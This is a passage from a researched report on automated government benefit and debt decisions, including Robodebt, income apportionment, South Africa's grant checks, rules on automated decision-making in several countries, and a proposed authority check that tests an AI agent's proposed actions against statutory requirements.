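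The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the program had made with no human involved and found that 93 per cent were wrong. That figure covers only those fully automated findings, not everyone the agency accused.

The claimants in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* argued mainly that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held, by four to three, that they could seek damages for this under the state's constitution. The state settled for $20 million. This report lists the case under procedure because the procedural claim survived, though no court held a trial.

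The claimants could also have relied more on the agency's lack of power to impose the penalties. Michigan's statute allowed fraud penalties only where someone had intentionally made a false statement or hidden information. An unanswered questionnaire is hardly evidence of intent, so the agency often had no more basis for its penalties than the Australian department had for those it imposed under Robodebt. But the argument about notice was sufficient on its own, and it applied even to people who had committed fraud.

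### Rules that authorised the wrong test

South Africa's government authorized its system through regulations, and the claimants challenged those regulations. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about 8 million people. Regulations made in April 2022 let people apply only online and in many cases made the computer's answer final. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. It could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else.

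The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The automated checks may not explain the whole fall, because the same regulations shut out people who could not apply online. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (January 2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the Gauteng High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. He ordered the government to accept applications in person and, over time, to raise both the grant and the income threshold.

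This case is the hardest of the six to sort. Formally, it is about legal power, because Twala struck down the rules that allowed the agency to run the checks. But he did so largely because those rules kept the grant from people who were entitled to social assistance, which sounds like a complaint about wrong answers.

Whether the answers were wrong depends on what they are compared with. Suppose a woman with no income applies, and the bank check finds money that her brother sent for a funeral. If the regulations count every deposit as income, the program applies them correctly when it refuses her, and is wrong only about whether she is destitute. Testing the program against the regulations would not reveal this mistake, and the same was true of the software that cancelled Australian job seekers' payments.

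The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the claimants, says the court also rebuked the National Treasury for overreaching into social development policy. If so, the court objected that the wrong body had decided, as in the humanities case. But this is the winning side's summary, and the objection was to who set the policy rather than to who or what decided each application.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury objects that Twala assumed the state should have budgeted for about 18 million eligible people rather than 8 to 10 million, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government warned that obeying the order could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether the government's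 kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones or internet access.

The claimants' case on appeal centred on accuracy. According to Roberts (2026), they cited a 33 per cent error rate in the database checks and the rejection of 99 per cent of applicants' appeals, and called such figures a "massive red flag". The error rate is the stronger evidence, because the high rejection rate could mean either that nobody looked at the files or that the original decisions were sound.

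The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is waiting for the judgment before it finalises a permanent replacement. If the appeal court restores the regulations, the bank checks will have a legal basis again.

### How often power decided the case

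| Case | System and people affected | What the court faulted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants, US (2026) | ChatGPT labels, used in ending more than 1,400 grants | Power: DOGE staff made the decision and had none. The terminations were also discriminatory. | The judge declared the terminations to be without legal effect. |
| *Ledgerwood*, Arkansas (2017–2019) | Formula for care hours in a program serving about 8,800 people | Power, which the department lacked because it had skipped a required procedure | A judge banned the formula, and an emergency rule restored it. |
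| *Bridges*, Wales (2020) | Face recognition that may have scanned 500,000 faces | **Hard to sort**: the police had a power without clear limits. They also broke procedural duties. | The police revised their policies and resumed. |
| *K.W.*, Idaho (2016) | Formula for the care budgets of about 4,000 disabled adults | Accuracy, treated as a breach of due process | The state agreed to develop a new method. |
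| *Bauserman*, Michigan (2022) | Program that made tens of thousands of fraud findings | Procedure, though the case never reached trial | The state paid $20 million. |
| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa (2025) | Automated checks on millions of applicants | **Hard to sort**: the rules giving the power were invalid, largely because they excluded people in need. | An appeal court has yet to rule. |

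Courts decided four of the six cases on the question of power, if that includes missing limits and invalid rules. Only the humanities case was simply about the wrong people deciding, like the mail room clerk who cancelled a parking permit. Accuracy was the main ground only in Idaho. The six cases are well known and involve different failures, so the count is weak evidence of how often courts in general rely on each ground.

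Challengers may rely on arguments about legal power because outsiders can read a statute but usually can't inspect a model. *Ledgerwood* fits this explanation well, since the claimants' lawyers could show that the department had given too little notice without knowing how the algorithm weighed anything. Bridges won without seeing the manufacturer's training data. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court decided who had made the decision even though the credit agency had kept its weights secret.

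The humanities case fits less well. In July 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) temporarily blocked the terminations, mainly on free speech grounds. The government had produced only 27 documents by then, and McMahon thought the claimants had not shown that they were likely to win their argument that DOGE lacked the power to act. After she ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which together with witness testimony showed who had really made the decisions. An agency can hide who made a decision as easily as it can hide a formula, and here the claimants needed McDonald's email rather than access to ChatGPT's weights.

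In Idaho the claimants fought for and obtained the formula, then won on accuracy. This suggests that secrecy discourages some claimants from arguing about accuracy, though one case is weak evidence. None of the six judgments is good evidence of why the lawyers chose their arguments, and lawyers usually plead whatever might work. The limits of judicial review also encourage arguments about power or procedure, because a claimant who can prove that a system makes mistakes still has to present them as unfairness, irrationality or a breach of some duty.

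Claimants who win because an agency lacked legal authority can also get less than they hoped for. The disabled people in Arkansas wanted their hours of care restored, but they won a ban that the department escaped by adopting a new rule. Idaho could not fix its formula that way, because the formula itself was faulty. A lawyer whose client needs more hours of care therefore has good reason to challenge a system's accuracy, even when its lack of legal authority would be easier to prove.

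## What follows when thousands of decisions lacked authority

Arkansas could keep using its formula once legislators approved an emergency rule, but a new rule does not always cover decisions an agency has already made. Suppose a department uses a program to claim 100,000 debts of $1,000 each. If it has the power to do this but charges 2 per cent of the people by mistake, it owes 2,000 people a total of $2 million in refunds. If it lacks the power, all 100,000 claims, worth $100 million, are in doubt, including the 98,000 for the right amount.

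The department will not know which 2,000 people it charged by mistake. It can wait for them to complain, though many never will, or it can recheck every file. A lack of legal authority is easier to trace because it affects every decision of the same kind, and one court ruling may settle the question for everyone. But the department then has to decide 100,000 cases again, give the money back, or persuade the legislature to change the law.

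### Money the government had no right to keep

An unauthorised decision has no legal force, but it usually has practical effect until somebody stops it. Few people who receive an official demand suspect that it is void, and a department can seize a tax refund before anyone goes to court. Under Robodebt, the Australian government recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 people. When Justice Murphy declared such debt decisions invalid in June 2021, the scheme had ended 19 months earlier and the government had already repaid $707.9 million.

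Because the demands lacked legal authority, people who had paid could sue for unjust enrichment, a claim to recover money that someone else has no legal ground to keep. Murphy thought that those who had paid averaged debts had good prospects. About 52,000 others had received unlawful demands but paid nothing, so they had no money to recover, and he thought that claims for negligence and distress were weak.

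The first settlement, in November 2020, added $112 million to the refunds, including legal costs. About 394,000 people shared it, which works out to roughly $280 each before legal costs were deducted. The money was mostly a substitute for interest.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents about what officials had known, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two former recipients sought to reopen the case in 2024, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), setting aside its approval of the first settlement but leaving Murphy's declaration in place. With legal and administrative costs, the new agreement could cost $548.5 million. Adding the first settlement brings the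 total to about $660 million on top of the refunds. Officials had told Cabinet that the scheme would save $1.1 billion.

The new claim was for misfeasance in public office. The claimants would have had to prove that officials acted beyond their power, knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it, and at least recklessly disregarded the risk of harm. The lack of authority therefore exposed the government to a claim that mistakes within the officials' power, however bad, could not have supported. The parties settled, so no court has ruled on whether the officials committed misfeasance.

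About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. Most can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or choose an individual assessment, which may bring much more. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and the individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### Income apportionment

Income apportionment is less well known than Robodebt but affected far more people. Until December 2020, Centrelink had to count wages for many benefits in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. An employer's pay period often straddled two benefit fortnights, and a payslip might not show which days the person had worked. Centrelink dealt with this by spreading the pay evenly over the days in the pay period and counting each day's share in the fortnight where it fell, which the law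 did not allow.

The method resembled Robodebt's averaging, but it typically spread a week's or a fortnight's pay rather than a year's, so its errors were much smaller. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament, reports that the practice went back more than 30 years and could affect debts of more than 3 million people, totalling $4.4 billion. Officials could not tell a Senate committee when it had started or why. Rudge and O'Donovan's *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (2026) reports that the department's software had applied it since 2003. In August 2023, the public learned from the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the practice was unlawful.

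Services Australia tested a sample of 970 debts involving wages and found that 614 relied on apportionment. Staff had enough evidence to recalculate 410 of them. Of these, 264 debts fell, 119 rose and 12 stayed the same, and in 15 cases the government owed the person money. The median fall was $99 and the median rise was $67. These figures are partly estimates, because only about 5 per cent of the recalculations used evidence of the exact days people earned the money.

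Matthew Chaplin's case tested what the department could do instead. He worked casually at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015 while receiving Youth Allowance, and mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. In October 2019 the department claimed $911.98 from him. By then his former employer had no record of which days he had worked. After the government conceded that apportionment was unlawful, the department proposed to count his wages in the fortnight he received them if it could not tell when he earned them. This reduced the debt to $806.16.

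Chaplin earned $473.55 from Monday 4 August to Sunday 10 August 2014, which his employer paid on 14 August. One benefit fortnight ended on Wednesday 6 August and the next began the following day.

| Method | Counted in the fortnight to 6 August | Counted in the fortnight from 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Apportionment | $202.95 | $270.60 |
| Date of receipt | $0 | $473.55 |
| Chaplin's argument | $0 | $0 |

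Chaplin argued that the department could not count this money because it could not show when he had earned it. The Full Federal Court rejected the argument two to one in July 2025. Justice Kennett dissented, reasoning that the Act produced a "single correct answer" for each fortnight and that lost records did not change that answer. In his view, the department could not demand the money unless it could prove the answer.

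In June 2026 all five judges in the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) ruled for the government. They read the Act as requiring an official to use the earliest event, whether the earning or the receipt of income, that she can be satisfied occurred in a particular fortnight. On this reading, the correct rate of a benefit can depend on what the official can find out. Both courts approved the method meant to replace apportionment, but neither held that apportionment had been lawful.

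### Supplying the authority afterwards

Parliament had made apportionment lawful by the time the High Court ruled, so the government no longer needed the replacement for most old debts. A law that retroactively authorizes decisions made without authority is called retrospective validation. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, a past decision "is taken never to have been" invalid merely because it used apportionment.

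The relevant part took effect on Friday 5 December 2025. Until then, a debt that someone had calculated this way in 2009 had no proper legal basis. The law now treats the debt as always having had one, although nobody has rechecked the payslip or changed the amount. The Act also allows apportionment in new calculations about the old periods if the pay period is known but the exact earning fortnight is not. It does not validate Robodebt's averaging, and it preserves some existing claims under judge-made law.

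In return, people can apply for a payment for each affected debt that relates to the period between September 2003 and December 2020. The minister told Parliament that the scheme would repay debts under $200 in full and pay $200, $400 or $600 for larger ones, with $600 for debts above $5,000. The Parliamentary Library points out that someone with five debts of $300 could receive $1,000, while someone with a single debt of $15,000 would receive $600. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up further claims over apportionment. People whose debts relate only to 1991 to 2003 are generally excluded, though the government accepts that the method was inconsistent with the law then too.

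The government had a reasonable practical case. The minister said that recalculating the debts by hand would take billions of dollars from frontline services. Many records no longer exist, and about 160,000 debts were stuck while officials waited for an answer, according to the Office of Impact Analysis (2025). Cancelling every affected debt would have given a windfall to people who had been overpaid. Rudge and O'Donovan report that recalculating the sampled debts reduced their total value by only about 7 per cent. Recalculation would also have increased what some people owed.

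The government also argued that the method must have been reasonable because hardly anyone had noticed or challenged it for decades. This is weak evidence, because to challenge it a recipient would have needed to know both how Centrelink had divided her wages and that the Act required something else.

Anglicare Australia, a network of charities, objected that validation "undermines confidence in the rule of law" and denies people proper consideration of their cases. The timing of the Act strengthens this objection. Parliament passed the bill on 26 November 2025, 20 days after the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal. The government had introduced the bill in September, so the bill was not a reaction to the High Court's decision. But the government was still changing the law while it was a party to the case. It later argued that the new rules would govern Chaplin's debt even if he won.

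Validation may also encourage agencies to act first and look for legal authority later. If officials expect Parliament to validate their decisions, they have less reason to consult a lawyer before they switch on a program. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* describes a later bill as the latest in a series responding to unlawful decisions by agencies, and adds that most of the agencies had not known they were breaking the law. This suggests that carelessness is a bigger danger than deliberate lawbreaking, but the prospect of validation also weakens the incentive to be careful. The compensation scheme does little to correct this, because taxpayers pay for it rather than the officials responsible.

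Rudge and O'Donovan also call the payments inadequate for most debts. The sample gives this claim little support, since $200 is about twice the median reduction, although the sample left out effects on family payments. Their point is stronger for people with unusually large errors, who can receive no more than $600 for each debt. It is stronger still for people with criminal convictions, because the Act has no procedure for revisiting them. The government has contacted 159 people whose prosecutions between 2018 and 2023 involved apportioned debts, and two people were in custody in November 2023 over affected matters. Rudge and O'Donovan argue that Parliament's later approval of the calculation does not make a conviction based on a miscalculated debt sound.

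Still, validating apportionment is much easier to defend than validating Robodebt would have been. If Parliament had approved Robodebt's averaging retrospectively, Nadia, who reported her income correctly and was never overpaid, would have owed $2,730. A method's accuracy is a good reason for a legislature to authorise it, but preferably before it is used, so that people can object before it costs them money.

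### When the amount was right

Colin, who really was overpaid by $2,730, is harder to compensate than Nadia. In *Chaplin*, both sides accepted that the Act itself creates a debt when someone is overpaid. But the department must give notice of the debt, which falls due 28 days later. The High Court of Australia said that an official giving this notice must form an opinion reasonably, based on the information she has and a correct understanding of the law. A person can therefore owe a debt and still receive an invalid demand for it.

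This suggests that Colin should get back whatever the department took, and that the department may claim it again once it has his payslips. If it has already used them to confirm that he owes the same amount, making the two sides exchange cheques would be pedantic. But he should also receive compensation for any harm the unlawful demand caused, such as a missed rent payment after the department seized his tax refund.

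The 2026 settlement comes fairly close to this. The department first calculated some people's debts by averaging, then recalculated them and found that these people owed at least as much as it had collected. They received nothing from the first settlement. Under the new one, if they show that the original demand caused them loss or certain kinds of distress, they can claim $1,000 or seek an individual assessment.

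People whose debts never involved averaging, and whose claims Murphy had thought weak, still receive no compensation. But the Parliamentary Library thinks Centrelink probably apportioned the income on many of the payslips they had sent in. If so, some people missed out on compensation because their debts seemed properly calculated, when officials had used apportionment, which was also unlawful. The Library also finds it unclear whether the validating Act covers these debts, because the Act's exception for Robodebt does not specifically mention averaged tax data.

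An agency might hope that materiality, the requirement that an error could realistically have changed the outcome, would keep most of its correct decisions valid. Chaplin lost in the Full Federal Court under a similar rule. The tribunal had misunderstood when a casual worker earns his wages, but the majority let the decision stand because the only answer the tribunal could have reached was $806.16.

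That reasoning would have protected few apportioned debts. Services Australia recalculated 410 of them, and all but 12 came out differently. Even a small difference would be enough to exclude a debt. An agency would also have to recalculate each debt to know whether the rule protected it, and avoiding that work was one of the main reasons for validating the debts.

When the law lets an official choose, there may be no right amount to compare with. Dean, the job seeker who ignored his employment provider for months, would probably have lost his payment if an official had considered whether to cancel it. But no official did, and the department cannot show that cancellation was the only possible decision. He should get the money, even though many people would think he didn't deserve it.

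## What government rules require before a system is used

Checking a system's legal basis before launch costs far less than later recalculating the debts it calculated. Australia, Canada and the United States have government rules that deal with the stage before launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide, updated in March 2025, advises Australian agencies on all kinds of automated decisions. Australia's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, updated in December 2025, sets requirements for AI. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board in 2019, binds most federal departments. In the United States, the President's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025.

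The fifth is the European Union's AI Act. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. EU legislators have postponed those requirements to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Judging by the cases so far, useful rules would require someone to identify the legal power, as a separate task from testing accuracy, and to check it again when the law changes. The rules would also name a person to sign.

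### Systems that the rules leave out

Robodebt's averaging, the job-seeker cancellations and the aged care tool all relied on fixed instructions written by people. Australia's AI policy does not cover such systems, as the independent member of parliament Chaney (2026) points out in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*. The American memorandum and the EU Act also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. But Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including a simple formula.

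Rules engines are easier to test for accuracy because an expert can read their rules and predict what they will do. That is one reason to leave them out of these requirements, but Robodebt's formula was unlawful even though it was simple enough to work through on paper.

### Naming the legal power

The Ombudsman's guide is the most explicit of the five and lists legal authority and testing as separate tasks. But the guide is voluntary, and Chaney writes that it is unclear whether any agency complies with it. The Ombudsman first issued the guide in 2007, so officials could have consulted it throughout Robodebt.

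Canada's directive requires a department to consult its lawyers from the concept stage of a project to make sure that its use of the system will comply with the law. The lawyers do not have to record which section of which Act gives the power. The directive separately requires the department to test data for bias and obtain peer review.

The directive also requires an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that adds up points for risk and sorts systems into four levels. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions, the system's risk score falls by 15 per cent. Suppose a benefits system scores 58 per cent of the maximum risk, which puts it in level III, where a person must make the final decision. With enough precautions, its score falls to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3 per cent, which puts it in level II, where a program may decide alone.

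Letting precautions offset risk points is sensible because precautions do reduce risk, but it would be a bad way to handle legal power. One question is whether the project will need new policy authority, which in Canada usually means Cabinet approval, and a "yes" adds points like any other risky answer. Peer review and good data can offset those points but can't make up for a missing statutory power, so it matters that the duty to consult lawyers is separate from the score.

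M-25-21 replaced an earlier American memorandum, M-24-10, which, according to Abiri, required public consultation, notice, monitoring and remedies for people whose rights AI might affect. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before launch, an impact assessment, human oversight and a route of appeal. These practices do not include identifying the statute that authorizes a decision, although agencies remain bound by their statutes. Testing ChatGPT on the humanities grants might have exposed its absurd labels, but not that Justin Fox had no power to end a grant.

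According to the EU Act's preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. A benefits system could therefore meet every requirement in the Act and still have no legal basis in the country that uses it. This division is reasonable because national parliaments decide who may cancel a pension. The Act is stricter about live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it only if national law allows it, and normally only after a judge or an independent authority has approved the particular use.

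According to Chaney, Australia's AI policy requires an impact assessment, an internal register of uses and an accountable official for each use. She does not list naming the authorising statute among its requirements.

### Who signs, and who looks again

In Canada, the senior official in charge of the program is responsible for the impact assessment. The original directive also required the head of the department to approve level III systems and the Treasury Board to approve level IV systems. Under the American memorandum, an official must accept the risk of a high-impact use, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice in writing. In the EU, the provider, often a private company, signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The public body that uses it must separately assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

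One Australian department's public statement on AI names its chief information officer as the accountable official. ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, marks that passage as template language. A chief information officer can vouch for the software but may never have read the Act it applies. In the job-seeker case, the policy staff and the lawyers relied on each other. Requiring one person to sign would have helped only if that person had to state which provision gave the power and who held it.

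The job-seeker system also shows why the fourth requirement matters, because Parliament changed a word of the Act while the software stayed the same. Under the EU Act, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change to the system. A public body must update its fundamental rights assessment when the listed contents go out of date, but these do not include the legal basis. American agencies must monitor how a system performs and how its use changes.

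Canada again comes closest to what is needed. Its departments must monitor a system's results, partly to check that the results comply with the program's legislation. This check still depends on someone understanding any amendment to that legislation, and DEWR thought the job-seeker amendment changed nothing.

| Rules | Must someone identify the legal power? | Separate from the accuracy test? | Who signs? | Who checks again when the law changes? |
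|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman's guide, Australia | Yes, but the guide is voluntary | Yes | The agency chooses | The agency, if it follows the guide |
| AI policy, Australia | Not among the requirements Chaney lists | Does not arise | An accountable official for each use | Nobody in particular |
| Directive, Canada | Nearly: lawyers must advise on compliance | Yes | The program's senior official, with higher approval for riskier systems | The department, by monitoring results against its legislation |
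| M-25-21, US | No | Does not arise | An official who accepts the risk | Nobody in particular |
| AI Act, EU | No, except for live face recognition by police | Does not arise | The provider | Nobody in particular |

Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. But a year later, Region (2026) reported that many were hard to find and some gave little detail.

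### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider changing the law to create a consistent framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). It also called for review rights and plain explanations, both of which the Ombudsman found lacking in aged care. The Commission asked departments to say on their websites when they automate decisions and to let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms.

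In recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The audits would cover technical aspects, fairness, bias and how easily people could use the system. They would not expressly cover legal authority, which is surprising because the scheme the commission investigated had none. The commission dealt with legal advice in other recommendations, but an auditor who kept to the wording of 17.2 could examine a system thoroughly without asking whether Parliament had allowed it. Publishing the business rules under recommendation 17.1 would help more, because an outside lawyer could compare them with the Act.

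The government accepted both of the commission's recommendations, which asked it only to consider a legal framework and a monitoring body. Chaney slightly overstated this commitment in a speech quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, telling Parliament that the government had accepted the framework and the body themselves. Brookes reports in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* that the government agreed in 2023 to consider a framework. Experts were already complaining then that its plan lacked groundwork and ambition.

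The Australian government held a public consultation on automated decision-making from November 2024 to January 2025, in which officials spoke with 46 stakeholders (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In April 2026 the government told Parliament that the department was developing a legislative framework that would apply to every kind of technology and make the safeguards in different Acts more consistent (*Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026). The government was also considering a right for people to request meaningful information about how an automated decision was made.

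On 20 July 2026, ministers listed the framework among their AI safety priorities. *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues) put the Attorney-General in charge and referred to "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions. It gave no deadline, did not mention legal authority, and added little to a project the department had been consulting on since 2024.

A smaller change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will require agencies and companies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they largely automate and the personal information they use. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty extends to ordinary software and can apply even where a person makes the final decision. It therefore covers the rules engines that the AI policy leaves out. But an agency could accurately describe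 a scheme like Robodebt in its privacy policy without mentioning which Act permitted it.

### Chaney's bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026 without waiting for the government to act. The bill would bind federal agencies. It would create a public register of systems, require agencies to assess risks before automating, and entitle people to notice and an explanation. Officials would have to be able to override high-risk systems, and the Ombudsman would audit them. This outline comes from OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a site that tracks the federal parliament. The site carries a warning that its summaries can contain errors.

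According to the summary, Chaney's bill prohibits unlawful automation. Automating a decision without legal authority is already unlawful, so the ban would change little by itself. Its value would come from making somebody check, before launch, whether the law allows the decision to be automated. Chaney's policy paper, on which she based the bill, suggests doing this through an agency's risk assessment, which should identify systems that are too risky to use, including any that are "likely to be unlawful".

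The paper includes legal authority in the same assessment as a decision's complexity and its effect on people's rights. An agency can reduce the risks from those two with more staff or closer checks, but no safeguard makes up for a lack of legal authority. If the bill's ban is separate from the risk assessment, as the summary suggests, an agency could not use good test results to offset illegality.

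The bill would also stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Unless an exception applied, the ban would have prevented the software from cancelling the payment of Joy, the job seeker who overslept, because the 2022 amendment had made that decision discretionary. But the ban would not have alerted anyone to the change. Officials who believed that the amendment altered nothing would have thought they were complying with the ban.

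OPAX's summary says that the bill grants no new power to automate. It regulates automation that other laws authorise, so an agency would still need a provision in its own Act, such as a deeming provision. A general power to automate would be quicker for agencies and would save Parliament from passing a clause for each program. But it would repeat the weakness of section 6A of the social security legislation, which has never made anyone consider a particular system. Under Chaney's approach, Parliament decides program by program whether a machine may act.

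Chaney considers independent oversight one of the most important parts of the scheme. Her paper argues that nobody identified or corrected Robodebt's illegality because there was no proper oversight. This is only partly right, because government lawyers and tribunal members identified the illegality several times, and officials steered the Ombudsman away from it. An audit power would therefore help most if the auditor could see an agency's legal advice and had to report on legality.

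### The costs of acting and of waiting

*Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, in the Kyabram Free Press, reports that the government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill because it is working on one of its own. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said the department was still consulting widely to make its framework "appropriate, effective, and durable". OPAX records no vote on Chaney's bill.

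Durability is a reasonable aim for a single law that would cover everything from Medicare rebates to visas, and a badly drafted duty could slow down millions of simple payments. Chaney partly agrees. She acknowledges that a right to review could burden the government if many people request one, and suggests leaving it out for some low-risk uses. She also accepts that publishing an algorithm might occasionally help people game it.

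The question with the most money at stake may be whether decisions remain valid when an agency skips a required step. If a missed risk assessment invalidated every later decision, it could put 100,000 correct payments in doubt, but a busy agency might treat the assessment as optional if missing it never affected validity. Australian courts decide such questions by working out what Parliament intended, so the drafters of the final law should specify the effect of a missed step.

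Waiting also has drawbacks. Chaney introduced her bill more than three years after the Royal Commission reported, and DEWR delayed binding rules for employment services while it waited for the same framework. The Kyabram Free Press also reports that the privacy regulator confirmed in January that at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making, but only four disclosed it explicitly on their websites.

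Parliament has continued to authorise automation. In August 2026 it passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Recipients will have to rely on an automated process to determine their entitlements. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) had objected in June that the bill would let a program decide people's support needs without setting the safeguards in law. The bill required the government to issue guidance but did not specify what it had to contain. Patricia Sparrow, who heads the Council on the Ageing, said governments should not automate important decisions before they have worked out the rules.

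The disability scheme may therefore end up like aged care, with a clear legal basis and no good way to correct a wrong result. According to Chaney's paper, which relies on earlier reports about the planned tool, even the Administrative Review Tribunal could only order a new assessment and have staff enter the answers again. If so, the tribunal, which ordinarily substitutes a better decision, would have to send the person back to the same program.

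## Building an authority check into an AI system

Most government rules on AI do not require anyone to name the statute that authorizes a decision, but an agency can build that requirement into its AI system in six steps.

1. Lawyers turn the statute into an authority record, a list of what the law requires for one kind of action.
2. The model proposes an action by filling in fixed fields.
3. Separate software tests the proposal against the record and refuses it unless every condition holds.
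4. If the proposal fails, the system does nothing, asks for the missing evidence or refers the case to an official.
5. The system logs which power it used.
6. When Parliament amends the statute, the agency suspends the record until a lawyer has checked it.

The parts of an authority check already exist, mostly in research papers from 2026 about AI agents in business. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest design, for work such as insurance claims, lending and benefits. The paper summarizes the problem as "An API right is not business standing." An API is the interface through which one program gives instructions to another, so a program may be technically able to make a payment that nobody has the standing to approve.

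### Writing the authority record

The record below covers the power to recover overpaid benefits, which officials used in Robodebt. It simplifies the Act, and its notice period and dates are invented.

| Entry | Record for raising a debt |
|---|---|
| Source of power | The provision that makes an overpayment a debt, in its exact words |
| Office-holder | An officer to whom the Secretary has delegated the power, listed by position |
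| Permitted actions | Propose a debt; send a debt notice once the officer has decided |
| Required facts and evidence | Income in each benefit fortnight, from payslips, bank statements or the employer's pay records |
| Required procedure | The person has received the figures and had 21 days to reply |
| Dates | Starts 1 July 2026, ends 30 June 2027, based on the Act as it stood on 1 July 2026 |

A lawyer should write the record with someone who knows the program and put the Act's words next to each condition. Otherwise the record can repeat the agency's mistake. With a record copied from Robodebt's staff instructions, every averaged debt would have passed the check. An outside lawyer who saw the Act's rule about fortnightly income next to an entry reading "annual total divided by 26" would have had a fair chance of noticing the conflict.

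Each kind of action needs its own record. Payslips that prove an overpayment would satisfy the record for debts but not the record for penalties, because penalties depend on what the recipient told the department or failed to tell it.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that a government department register each of its AI agents with a file naming the officer who holds the statutory power and the scope given to the agent. If the statute reserves an act for the officer, the system refers it to that officer before the agent does anything. They have not yet tested the design. They give Robodebt as an example of the harm they want to prevent. The file's entry on evidence would have mattered in that case, but naming the officer would have done little to stop it, because Robodebt's officers did have a power to recover overpayments.

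An officer who claims an old debt today uses today's power, but the rules on how income affects a benefit may be the ones in force when the person was paid, and those rules changed in December 2020. The record therefore has to cover both the current power and the rules that applied at the time of payment. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, if the program cannot determine which version of a rule applies to a case, it pauses the case instead of picking one.

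### One proposal, from start to finish

Suppose an agent reviews the file of Nadia, who was never overpaid. The file contains her annual total from the tax office and her own fortnightly reports. The agent concludes that she was overpaid and submits this:

```
action:      send_debt_notice
person:      Nadia
period:      13 benefit fortnights
amount:      $2,730
evidence:    tax office annual total
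confidence:  0.97
```

Ordinary software can read fixed fields reliably, which it could not do with a paragraph of argument. Agents already work this way when they use tools. The model writes a request that names a function and its inputs, and another program carries it out. The authority check sits between the two:

```
check(proposal, case_file, today):
    record = record that permits proposal.action today
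    if there is no record, or it is suspended:
        return REFUSE
    for each fact in record.required_facts:
        if case_file has no accepted evidence of it:
            return ASK_FOR_EVIDENCE
    for each step in record.required_procedure:
        if case_file does not show the step:
            return REFER_TO_OFFICIAL
    if record.office_holder has not decided:
        return REFER_TO_OFFICIAL
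    return ALLOW

if the check crashes or times out: REFUSE
```

The proposal to send Nadia a debt notice passes the first test because a current record covers debt notices. It fails on income evidence because the record requires evidence for each benefit fortnight and does not list an annual total as accepted evidence. The check returns ASK_FOR_EVIDENCE, so nobody sends Nadia a letter. A confidence of 0.9999 would not change the result, because the code does not use confidence.

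The agency then uses whatever power the Act gives it to ask her employer for pay records. The records show that she earned nothing while on benefit, so the agent no longer has a debt to propose.

A proposal about Colin, who really was overpaid, would fail at the same point, but his pay records would then supply the evidence. The agency would send him the figures, wait 21 days and pass the file to the officer. The check would return ALLOW only after the officer had decided that he owed $2,730. The check can confirm that she recorded a decision, but not that she thought about it.

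A lawyer should decide once, when writing the record, whether the model's score counts as evidence of what Nadia earned. Someone might argue that it does if the model is right 97 times in 100, and for jobs with very steady pay this could be a close legal question. If the program could count its own confidence as evidence, it would decide the question again in every case, and always accept the score.

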